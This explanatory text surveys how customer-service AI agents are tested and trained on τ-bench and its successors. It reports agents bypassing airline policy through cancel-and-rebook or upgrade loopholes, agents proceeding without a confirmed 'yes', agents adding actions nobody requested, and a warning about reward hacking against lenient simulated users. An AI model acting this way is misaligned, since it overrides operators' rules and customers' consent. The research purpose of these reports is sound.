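The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the facts the customer needed. For example, when a shop customer asks how much money she would save in each of two ways, the program searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64".

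Rewarding the final state of the database only works if each task has a single right outcome. If Mia's instruction didn't name a card, two equally good conversations could leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each task, read the result, rewrote the instruction where it was ambiguous and tried again.

### A request the agent should refuse

In another task, Mia has a basic economy ticket to Los Angeles and wants to go to San Francisco instead. The agent looks up the booking and has to refuse, because the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. But she bought the ticket 21 hours ago, so the agent may still cancel it. The agent offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one, and she decides just to cancel. In the correct final database, the reservation is cancelled and nothing else has changed.

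If she had bought the ticket three days earlier without insurance, the agent would have had to refuse the cancellation as well, and the expected final database would be the same as the initial one. An agent that does whatever the customer asks would fail such a task, but an agent that misunderstood everything and did nothing would pass it.

### Succeeding every time

An airline with thousands of similar requests needs an agent that handles them correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If every attempt has an 80% chance of success and the attempts are independent, then

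pass^4 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41,

and pass^8 is about 0.17. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, for the same agent at k = 4. That suits a programmer who can run four versions of some code and keep the one that works, but an airline can't book four flights and keep the right one.

To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run the task n times and count the successes, c. They then divide the number of ways to choose k of the c successes by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 70 sets of four attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21.

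An agent with an average success rate of 80% has a pass^4 of 41% if every task is equally hard for it. If it instead always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^4 is 80%. Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and just under 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 2% in all eight.

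### MUA-RL: the customer joins the training

StateAlign trains its agent on short exchanges with recorded replies. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has the agent hold whole conversations during training, with GPT-4o playing the customer and tools connected to a working database. The simulated customer therefore responds to what the agent has just said, even if it was a bad question.

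They trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the cold start, each model imitated about 2,000 conversations produced by other language models. In the second, it attempted each of τ-bench's 165 tasks eight times, and GRPO compared the attempts. As in Search-R1, the training loss excluded text the agent hadn't written, in this case the customer's messages and the tools' output.

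The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues gave no reward for well-formed calls or correct tool names, since they thought such rewards discourage agents from experimenting. They also dropped τ-bench's second check, which requires the agent to mention particular facts, because it interfered with learning the right tool calls. An agent that makes the right booking but misstates the price therefore still receives a reward of 1.

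| Model | Shop | Airline | Telecom | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 40.0% | 11.0% | 19.1% | 11.8% |
| 8B, after cold start | 36.7% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| 8B, MUA-RL | 56.5% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 14.6% |
| 14B, original | 46.9% | 13.0% | 29.9% | 17.6% |
| 14B, after cold start | 50.8% | 23.0% | 23.5% | 22.4% |
| 14B, MUA-RL | 65.9% | 42.0% | 33.4% | 25.3% |
| 32B, original | 47.6% | 18.5% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
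| 32B, after cold start | 58.9% | 36.0% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| 32B, MUA-RL | 72.6% | 46.5% | 28.3% | 28.4% |

The gains in the first two columns are large, but the agents trained on those tasks 25 times. The telecom column is a better test. Its tasks come from τ²-bench, Sierra's June 2025 successor to τ-bench, which adds technical support tasks in which the customer also has tools. On these, the finished agents beat the original models by only 2.7 to 3.5 points, and much of the improvement from reinforcement learning only recovered what the models had lost in the cold start.

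On BFCL, most of the improvement came from the cold start. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 19.3%, about the same as the original model. The best evidence that the training carries over comes from ACEBench Agent, another tool-use test that includes simulated users, where reinforcement learning added six to eight points to the scores after the cold start.

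As training went on, the agents also handed fewer customers over to a human. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents were dropping tools that contribute little. But handovers may have declined for the same reason as abstention under exact match. A needless handover scores 0, the same as a failed attempt, so an agent loses no reward by attempting the task instead.

### Customers who are hard to hear

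The customers in these experiments answer the agent's questions clearly. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested agents when parts of the customer's replies were missing. With a probability of 20% or 40%, they replaced each sentence in a reply with a marker indicating that it was inaudible. For example, a customer might ask to return a water bottle, give the order number and request a refund to her card, and the agent would receive everything except the order number. The simulated customer's first message always arrives intact, and she doesn't know when later sentences are lost.

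Bao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on the shop tasks in τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of tasks about booking restaurants, hotels and trains. The table shows how often the larger model succeeded on τ²-bench.

| Customers in training | Tested with clear customers | Tested with 20% masked | Tested with 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 40.5% | 32.0% |
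| Clear | 53.9% | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| 20% masked | 45.1% | 39.2% | 40.2% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

The agent trained on clear customers lost 12.7 points when 40% of the sentences were missing. Agents trained on masked customers did no better with masked customers and did worse with clear ones. Neither mixing different levels of masking nor raising the level gradually helped by more than the noise. On ToolWOZ, the 4-billion-parameter agents trained on clear and heavily masked customers scored 74.6% and 74.8% at the heaviest masking.

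The τ²-bench results are quite noisy because they come from 34 tasks. With the smaller model, the agent trained on heavily masked customers scored 5.6 points higher than the one trained on clear customers, a difference that is also within the margin of error. The experiments rule out a large, dependable benefit but not a small one.

### Why more questions did not help

If information is missing, the agent could ask for it. Bao and colleagues tried this on ToolWOZ by telling the agent that the customer's reply might be incomplete and that it should ask the customer to repeat it before making a tool call. The agent asked five times as often after a masked reply. At the heaviest masking, success rose 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell 1.2 points for the trained one.

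To see what would have helped, the researchers took 150 ToolWOZ conversations at a point where the masking seemed to have removed something the task needed. They continued each conversation in several ways and compared the rewards with those from continuing as before.

| What happens next | Gain |
|---|---|
| The agent receives the original reply | 11.0 points |
| The agent asks the customer to repeat it, once | 4.5 points |
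| The agent asks whenever anything is masked | 1.3 points |
| The agent gets a list of the missing booking details | 1.5 points |

Asking one question at the right moment recovered 41% of the loss, while asking every time recovered 12%. A later check found that 39 of the 150 conversations had not lost any required booking detail. In the 105 conversations with correct labels, the single question recovered 25% of the loss.

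The rule for when a question is worthwhile explains part of this. Many masked sentences contain nothing the task depends on, so asking about them doesn't raise the chance of success. But each question uses up one of the agent's 16 turns. (CIGAsk, a method covered later whose developers also tested it on τ-bench, tries to reward only the questions whose answers make a difference.)

The agent also noticed most obvious gaps. When the masking removed an order number, an address or a similar detail on τ²-bench, an agent trained on masked customers asked for it in 76% of cases and nearly always got it. Bao and colleagues estimate that such missing details account for about one of the 12.7 points. They think the agent's main weakness is losing track of what the task still requires. When asked which booking details were missing, the 4-billion-parameter models named 62 to 65% of the missing ones but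 also 53 to 58% of those the customer had already given. A much larger model named 75% of the missing details and 2% of those already given. But giving the agent the list of missing details hardly helped, so losing track can't be the whole problem.

Bao and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent's questions, first with a bonus of 0.1 for any attempt to recover lost information, and then with a bonus only for attempts that succeeded. Neither bonus changed how often the agent made such attempts. In 93 to 98% of GRPO's groups, the bonus added no training signal beyond the task reward.

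### STAGPO: comparing turns in the same situation

GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. Comparing what different attempts did at the same point would be more informative, but two free-text conversations almost never reach the same point with identical wording.

Bao and colleagues' method, State-Grouped Policy Optimization (STAGPO), has the agent write a note, hidden from the customer, before every action. The note records what the task needs, which information is missing, and how the agent is filling the gap, including the results of its last tool calls. On ToolWOZ, a program reduces each note to the pending task, which details are already known, and the kind of result the last call returned. It ignores the details' values, so an attempt in which the customer wants a table for two can match one in which she wants a table for six. If turns from at least three of the eight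 attempts match, the program compares them.

Each turn in such a group gets a value

G = 0.95^(turns left) × final reward,

and a step advantage of (G − group mean) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the task. STAGPO adds this to GRPO's usual advantage.

In an example adapted from Bao and colleagues, three of eight attempts at a restaurant booking reach a point where the agent knows the area, the food and the number of people but not the day. Four of the eight attempts succeed, so σ is 0.5 and GRPO's advantage is +1 for each success and −1 for each failure.

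| What the agent does | Turns left | Final reward | G | Step advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day | 3 | 1 | 0.86 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day | 5 | 1 | 0.77 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
| Books without it | 11 | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

Training now discourages booking without the day about twice as strongly as it discourages the other turns in the failed attempt that match no group. The note doesn't have to be accurate, because if the agent makes the same mistake in every attempt, the program still compares similar turns.

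The next table shows results for agents that trained and were tested with 40% masking.

| Test and model | GRPO | Best other method | STAGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolWOZ, 2B | 72.0% | 74.0% | 76.8% |
| ToolWOZ, 4B | 74.8% | 77.9% | 81.5% |
| τ²-bench, 2B | 24.0% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 39.2% | 41.7% | 42.7% |

The ToolWOZ gains are the most convincing. The same agents also outperformed the GRPO-trained agents when customers were clear, by 5.4 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. The gains seem to come from comparing turns, because a 2-billion-parameter agent that wrote the notes but was trained with ordinary GRPO scored only 60.1%.

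The τ²-bench gains are less certain. For the larger model, STAGPO's one-point lead over an agent trained on a mixture of masking levels is within the noise. For the smaller one, STAGPO's lead over GRPO is 16.6 points, mainly because that GRPO agent scored only 30.7%, below the untrained model. Another GRPO agent trained on equally masked customers scored 38.9%, although on a somewhat different set of tasks. STAGPO also had the help of a modified reward on τ²-bench, which gave partial credit for correct changes to the database and a small penalty for tool errors.

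### The missing "yes"

The airline and the shop both require the agent to get an explicit "yes" before it changes anything. Yao and colleagues pointed out from the start that their reward can't measure this, because the database ends up the same whether or not the agent waited for an answer.

Bao and colleagues' masking incidentally shows what an agent learns from such a reward. When the customer's "yes" was inaudible, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training on customers whose replies were clear, it went ahead 78% of the time. In these cases the customer had agreed, so going ahead did no harm. But the agent couldn't know that, because a "no, wait" would have been just as inaudible.

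### A loophole in the airline's policy

A database check can also mark a reasonable solution as a failure. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it released in November 2025, Anthropic describes what the model did when customers asked to change basic economy flights. The answer key expected a refusal. The model found two ways round the rule:

- It cancelled the booking and made a new one, on the grounds that this was not a modification.
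- It upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allows even for basic economy, and then changed the flights, which the policy allows for every other fare. Sometimes it moved the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards.

The model's written reasoning suggested sympathy for the customers. It wrote "This is heartbreaking" about one who had to travel after a death in the family. The model's behavior wasn't reward hacking, since its score went down.

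Anthropic has judged this behaviour in different ways. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), by Mikaela Grace and colleagues, says the model "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole but came up with a better solution for the user. The system card treats the loopholes as a gap between the letter of an instruction and its spirit. An airline that sells cheap tickets because passengers can't change them would presumably prefer the refusal.

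But the policy is ambiguous. In Yao and colleagues' own illustration of the San Francisco request, the agent offers to cancel and rebook, and the policy doesn't say whether an upgraded ticket still counts as basic economy. When Anthropic added wording that ruled out any route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes. An agent trained on the original tasks would get no such explanation, only a reward of 0 for one reading of the rule and 1 for the other.

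### Errors in the answer keys

The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL's public agent leaderboard flags 24 of the 50 original airline tasks for faults such as incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. The best agent listed there succeeds on 58.8% of the full set. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an agent that succeeds on 83.1% of the 26 remaining tasks.

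Faulty keys can also hide differences between models. In Anthropic's tests on the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the tasks, including those with loopholes, the scores were 87.8% and 77.4%. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline section to compare models.

Such errors do more damage in training. MUA-RL trained its agents on all 50 original airline tasks, so wherever the answer key was wrong, the reward pushed them towards the wrong outcome. Part of their improvement on those same tasks may come from learning the mistakes.

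Sierra released a corrected version, τ³-bench, in March 2026. The notes in *tau2-bench*, the project's code repository, list more than 75 fixes to the airline, shop and banking tasks. The fixes remove wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions and repair tasks with impossible constraints. Many draw on SABER, an analysis Cuadron and colleagues published in 2025.

### Where current models stand

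The older tasks are now fairly easy for the best models. Sierra's *τ-voice* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, score about 85% in text conversations, compared with 54% for GPT-4.1. Anthropic measured 98.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the telecom tasks, after adding to the instructions for both the agent and the customer.

τ³-bench therefore adds a harder domain. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), the agent works for a bank, and instead of receiving the policy at the start, it has to find the rules in a collection of 698 documents. A task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls on average. Some of the tools appear only in the documents, so the agent can't use them until it has found the right page.

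When Sierra launched it in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt and 9.3% in all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later raised these figures to 37.4% and 20.6%. In the newest ranking, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%.

Finding the documents is only part of the difficulty. At launch, the best score was only about 40% even when Sierra gave the agent the relevant documents. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 with fewer searches per task (9.1 versus 19.4). It wrote more precise queries and searched again when the customer brought up something new.

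Sierra also found that many models take the right actions and then add a helpful one that nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. The database check does catch this mistake, because the expected database doesn't contain the dispute.

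## 451 people on τ-bench: does completing the task satisfy the user?

τ-bench checks the database after a conversation in which a language model plays the customer, so its scores don't show whether a person would be happy with the service. To find out, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put 451 people in the simulated customer's place. They recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants held three conversations on each of the 165 tasks, 495 in all. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and the database reward stayed the same.

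Each participant read the customer's instruction, chatted with the agent and then filled in a survey. The first question asked whether the agent had completed the task, with five possible answers:

- No, because of a policy that the agent clearly explained
- No, the task failed
- Partially
- Yes
- Fully, beyond expectations

Participants also rated the agent's efficiency, the number of clarifying questions, the effort of answering them, how human the agent seemed, how smooth the conversation was and whether they would use the agent again. Finally, they gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

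### Reward against ratings

The agent earned the reward in 63.6% of conversations. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations where it didn't, and failed or only partly successful in 33% of those where it did. The reward was therefore only weakly associated with participants' judgments, with a Cramér's V of 0.168 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Quality ratings were also nearly the same with and without the reward, and Zhou and colleagues call the reward largely orthogonal to the quality people perceive.

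A correct refusal can earn the reward without satisfying the user. If the policy had ruled out both changing and cancelling Mia Li's ticket, the agent would have earned a reward of 1 for refusing, and she would have got neither. Of the conversations in which participants reported a clearly explained policy refusal, 81% earned the reward. The 33% probably includes many of these, since the survey lists them under "no", so it overstates how often rewarded agents did poor work. Annoyance doesn't affect the reward either. One participant had to tell the agent "Wrong reservation" twice, but such corrections don't affect the database check as long as the final booking is right.

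The opposite mismatch can arise when the customer doesn't notice an error. If the agent charged the wrong one of Mia's credit cards, it would earn 0, but she might well click "yes". A participant may also forget part of the instruction. If she is supposed to return one item and exchange another but mentions only the return, she can get everything she asked for, yet the agent earns 0 because the database lacks the exchange.

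In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated customer on τ-bench's shop tasks. They found that the user alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulated customer.

Neither the reward nor the survey reliably measures good service. The reward depends on τ-bench's answer keys, which contain errors, and the participants who answered the survey couldn't inspect the database. They were also paid to play a role, so they had less reason to care about the departure time of a flight they would never take. Every conversation used the same agent, so the study can't show whether a better agent would raise both the reward and the ratings.

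### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. GPT-4o, an older model that researchers have often used in this role, differed from people like this:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
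| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and a ZIP code, and the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When the agent later asked which order it was, the participant typed "I am not sure". GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the participant needed eight. In an airline task, the agent pointed out that a reservation was for the wrong trip. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

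The simulated customers generally gave more information early and complained less about errors than people did. GPT-4o sounded unsure twice as often as people, while UserLM-8B, a model trained to write like a user, sounded unsure less often than people, in only 3.0% of its messages.

Most general-purpose models, when simulating customers, were easier for the agent to serve than people were. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and as high as 77.8% with a simulated customer. It fell below 63.6% with the four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

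Simulated customers also rated the agent more highly than people did. GPT-5.1's overall rating was higher by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points out of 5, and its rating of how human the agent seemed was higher by 55% of the scale. However, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

If GPT-5.1 added 0.7 points to every conversation's rating, it wouldn't harm GRPO training, because the group's average would rise by the same amount. A simulated customer could harm training if it gave every conversation nearly the same rating, or if it preferred different conversations than people do.

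### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine these comparisons in an index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts describe behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, clarification and reactions to errors. Each part averages several measures, and the score for one measure is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulated customer's figure and H is the figure for people. For politeness, GPT-4o gets 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

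The fifth part compares the agent's success rates. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap between success with people and success with the simulated customer at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. The result is the calibration error, ECE. The sixth part, Eval, measures how closely the simulated customer's survey answers match people's. The index is the plain average:

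USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

| Part | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 32.6 |
| D2: information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.9 |
| D3: clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 46.6 |
| D4: reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 44.9 |
| Success rates, 100 · (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.1 |
| Survey answers (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.4 |
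| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **59.2** |

The first column compares groups of participants with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people, and Claude Opus 4 ranked near the bottom, although it is a strong model in other respects.

The index weights writing style and the agent's success rate equally, although success rate probably matters more for training. Its behaviour scores also rely on matching words and patterns, so "useless" counts as a reaction to an error even if the customer is describing a broken kettle.

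Asking a model to act more like a person did not help. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, sound unsure and show frustration, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The model became less polite, as intended, but showed no more emotion than before. It now expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people.

### Which people simulators represent worst

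A simulated customer may be a poor substitute for many people even if it resembles the average participant. In January 2026, Seshadri and colleagues tested this with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used GPT-4o as the agent and chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six success rates with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%.

The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Its average with the simulated customer was 50% by design, so a developer relying on the simulation would have estimated the success rate about right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. The calibration errors, calculated much as in the index but in percentage points, were 11.7 for the first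 group and 20.3 for the second.

The gap in success between the two groups was 8 points at ages 18 to 34, 12 points at ages 35 to 54, and 19 points at ages 55 and over. However, the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. All participants outside the United States were between 18 and 34, so the table covers only that age group.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
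|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. Some of the calibration error in every group is probably chance, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of only five runs each. The agent may have failed a task all five times by chance, and would then do better on it with any customer.

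### What an agent learns from an easy customer

If every customer in the agent's training gives the order number at once and accepts mistakes politely, the agent can't practice getting missing details from customers or recovering after its mistakes annoy them.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built simulated users with four difficult habits: requesting services the agent can't provide, digressing, losing patience and sending incomplete messages. The simulator still ensures that the agent eventually gets all the information it needs. On τ-bench, digressions reduced success most, lowering GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 45.5% to 39.5%. Impatience hardly affected that model's success rate, but it made all five models apologise much more, which used up some of their limited steps.

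The researchers then trained a model with 3 billion parameters to imitate successful conversations about travel and restaurant bookings. They trained one version only on conversations with cooperative users, and another on equal shares of conversations with the four difficult kinds of user.

| Users in the test | Trained on cooperative users | Trained on difficult users |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
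| Request unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Digress | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Lose patience | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Send incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |

Bao and colleagues found no such benefit from training with partly inaudible customers. This may be because Shim and colleagues' model copied conversations in which another agent had already dealt with the difficult user, while an agent trained with GRPO has to learn to do so by itself.

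Simulated users can differ from real ones without much effect on an agent's success. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested a robot-control agent on 50 tasks in which it could ask the user questions. It succeeded 29 times with a simulated user and 27 times with a person, although the person's replies averaged 4.3 words and the simulated user's 30.2. The agent did worse with the person mostly when a short reply didn't identify the right object.

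### Better simulated users

Two studies from October 2026 aim to improve simulated users, but they define improvement differently. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) aims for a simulated user that follows its instruction exactly. Its simulator keeps its goals in a stack, with the current one on top. If an airline agent asks for a booking number, the simulator puts "give the number" on top of "change the flight", answers, removes the finished item and returns to changing the flight. It updates the stack before writing each message, which makes it less likely to drop a goal.

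Zheng and colleagues found that when an agent succeeded with one of five other simulators, the simulated user had broken at least one of its rules in 48.1 to 60.6% of cases. With ARGUS, the figure was 33.6%. Some simulators had revealed information too early or given in when the agent struggled. The researchers warn that rewarding only task success could teach an agent to exploit such help, a form of reward hacking. However, they trained simulators rather than agents, and didn't test whether ARGUS makes an agent better with people. A simulated user that always obeys its rules would also be unrealistic, since real participants forget parts of their instructions.

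Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, aim for realism instead. They trained their simulator on human conversations and users' own accounts of what they were thinking, then on 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements midway. They used the simulator to train an agent with GRPO, then tested the agent in eight environments with nine simulated users it had not encountered in training. The agent averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and did better with all nine.

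Phan and colleagues also report that their simulators come closer than GPT-5.5 does to τ-bench's human success rate of 63.6%. But this comparison uses GPT-5.5 as the agent, while the 63.6% matches what Zhou and colleagues measured with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. A newer agent might also do better with people.

The best evidence that the choice of simulated user affects real users comes from writing tasks. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a model instructed to act like a user, and the other was the same model further trained on real users' messages. Two judge models scored the conversations in both cases.

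Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Then 283 people compared the assistants while writing a blog post, a story or a personal statement. They preferred this assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time over the untrained one and 57.3% of the time over the one trained with the role-playing model.

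Copying real users' messages may not be enough for customer service, where the simulated user must also stick to a detailed task. UserLM-8B, which was trained in much the same way, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has simulated users rate each reply during the conversation. An assistant rewarded with these ratings did better on a benchmark than one rewarded with an outside judge's scores. That study didn't test the assistant with people, and Suh and colleagues' assistants used no tools, so it is unclear whether a more realistic simulated customer would produce a booking agent that people prefer. Composer, covered later, learns from real users instead.

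## CIGAsk: rewarding a question for what its answer reveals

A reward for the final result seldom teaches an agent to ask. A question uses a turn, and it helps only if the user replies usefully and the agent acts correctly on the reply. If the airline agent asks the right question but enters the wrong date, training discourages the question along with the error. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such rollouts "honorable failures" in *InfoPO*.

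*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports a related problem in dialogues where an agent has to work out which object a user means. A model that had only imitated example dialogues gave the right answer after the right number of questions in 85.9% of the dialogues that needed two questions and 47.9% of those that needed three. A model trained with GRPO did so in 66.0% and 25.0%.

The experiments with partly inaudible customers showed that asking more often isn't enough by itself. In the same object dialogues, an untrained model that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a system that never asked. Most of the untrained model's questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart.

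In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) therefore reward each question separately, according to how much the user's reply helps. They call the method CIGAsk, after "counterfactual information gain". Information gain is how much a reply reduces uncertainty. It is counterfactual here because the method compares what happened with what would have happened without the reply.

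### One ambiguous question

In one task, the agent has a company's tax table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" without mentioning a year. The user means the end of 2019, and the right answer is 73,260.

At each step, the agent can think, ask the user a question or give its final answer. It may ask up to three questions. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended meaning, but it is instructed to answer only what the agent asked, to push back on vague questions and not to state any figures.

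An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user replied that the question was about the operating loss carryforward, which gave the model no new information, and the model answered 131,028. The CIGAsk agent asked, "Which period are you asking about?" The user replied that it was 2019, and the agent answered correctly.

### Scoring the reply

To score a question, a separate copy of the model calculates how probable the right answer is, first with the user's reply in the conversation and then with the reply removed. The question itself stays in both versions. The score is

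IG = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it).

Suppose the model asks a question and gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.8 with it. The score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the reply to "Could you provide more context?" leaves the probability at 0.2, the score is 0. A reply that makes the right answer less probable gives a negative score. CIGAsk limits the score to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the first question gets a reward of about 0.42.

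The score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. A reply that raises the probability of success from 0.02 to 0.08 also scores 1.39, although the increase is only 0.06. The rule for when a question is worth asking depends on the difference instead, so CIGAsk can overvalue questions that leave the agent almost as likely to fail as before.

Li and colleagues apply the score only to the question, not to the whole rollout. They standardise it against the scores of other questions in the same GRPO group, separately from the final reward. If two of five attempts include a question, and the questions score 0.42 and 0.03, the mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation is 0.195. The first question gets an advantage of +1 and the second gets −1. These advantages always add up to zero, so the score can teach the agent which questions to ask but can't make it ask more often overall. If only one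 attempt includes a question, its score equals the mean and has no effect.

### Rewarding the decision to ask

A second term rewards the decision to ask. It uses labels in the training data that mark whether each question is ambiguous. The agent doesn't see the labels.

| User's question | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so only the gap within each row matters. The gap is 0.6 for ambiguous questions and 0.3 for clear ones, so failing to ask lowers the reward twice as much as asking needlessly. Li and colleagues add this term to the token-F1 score of the final answer. An agent that asks about an ambiguous question and then answers correctly gets 1.3, and one that guesses correctly without asking gets 0.7.

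### What CIGAsk achieved

The main test was PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables and text. All the systems listed in the table use a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The trained systems first imitated about 1,300 example conversations.

| System | Token-F1 | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose between asking and answering | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
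| Imitation only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and question score | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and reward for deciding to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk, with all three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

When rewarded only for its final answer, the agent asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions. The reward for deciding to ask accounted for most of the difference in how often it asked. The question score seems to have made the questions more useful. In conversations where the agent asked something, its final answers scored an average of 0.768 with the question score and 0.700 without it, though the two agents didn't ask about the same questions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the question score lowered this average to almost zero.

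Li and colleagues trained each version only once, and the F1 scores seem to vary a good deal by chance. Lowering the 0.3 in the table of rewards to 0.1 gave an F1 of 0.702, which is worse than the 0.736 from removing that term. Differences of five or six points between versions may therefore mean little, but the differences in how often the agents asked are much larger.

The agent still asks many needless questions. About 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, roughly three fifths of the agent's requests for clarification were in response to questions that were already clear. The problem may be specific to the model, since a version of Google's Gemma trained the same way asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones.

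The method also depends on a competent simulated user. Replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter model hardly changed the results, but with a 3-billion-parameter model, F1 fell to 0.677 and the agent asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. In a check of eight conversations, the smallest user model gave only one reply that matched its intended meaning. In one case, it answered "research and development" when the intended meaning was selling and administrative costs. A good question then earns a poor score because the reply is wrong.

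### Why the scoring model is frozen

The model that calculates the probabilities is a copy that doesn't change during training. If the agent scored its own questions, the same question and reply could earn different scores as training changed the agent.

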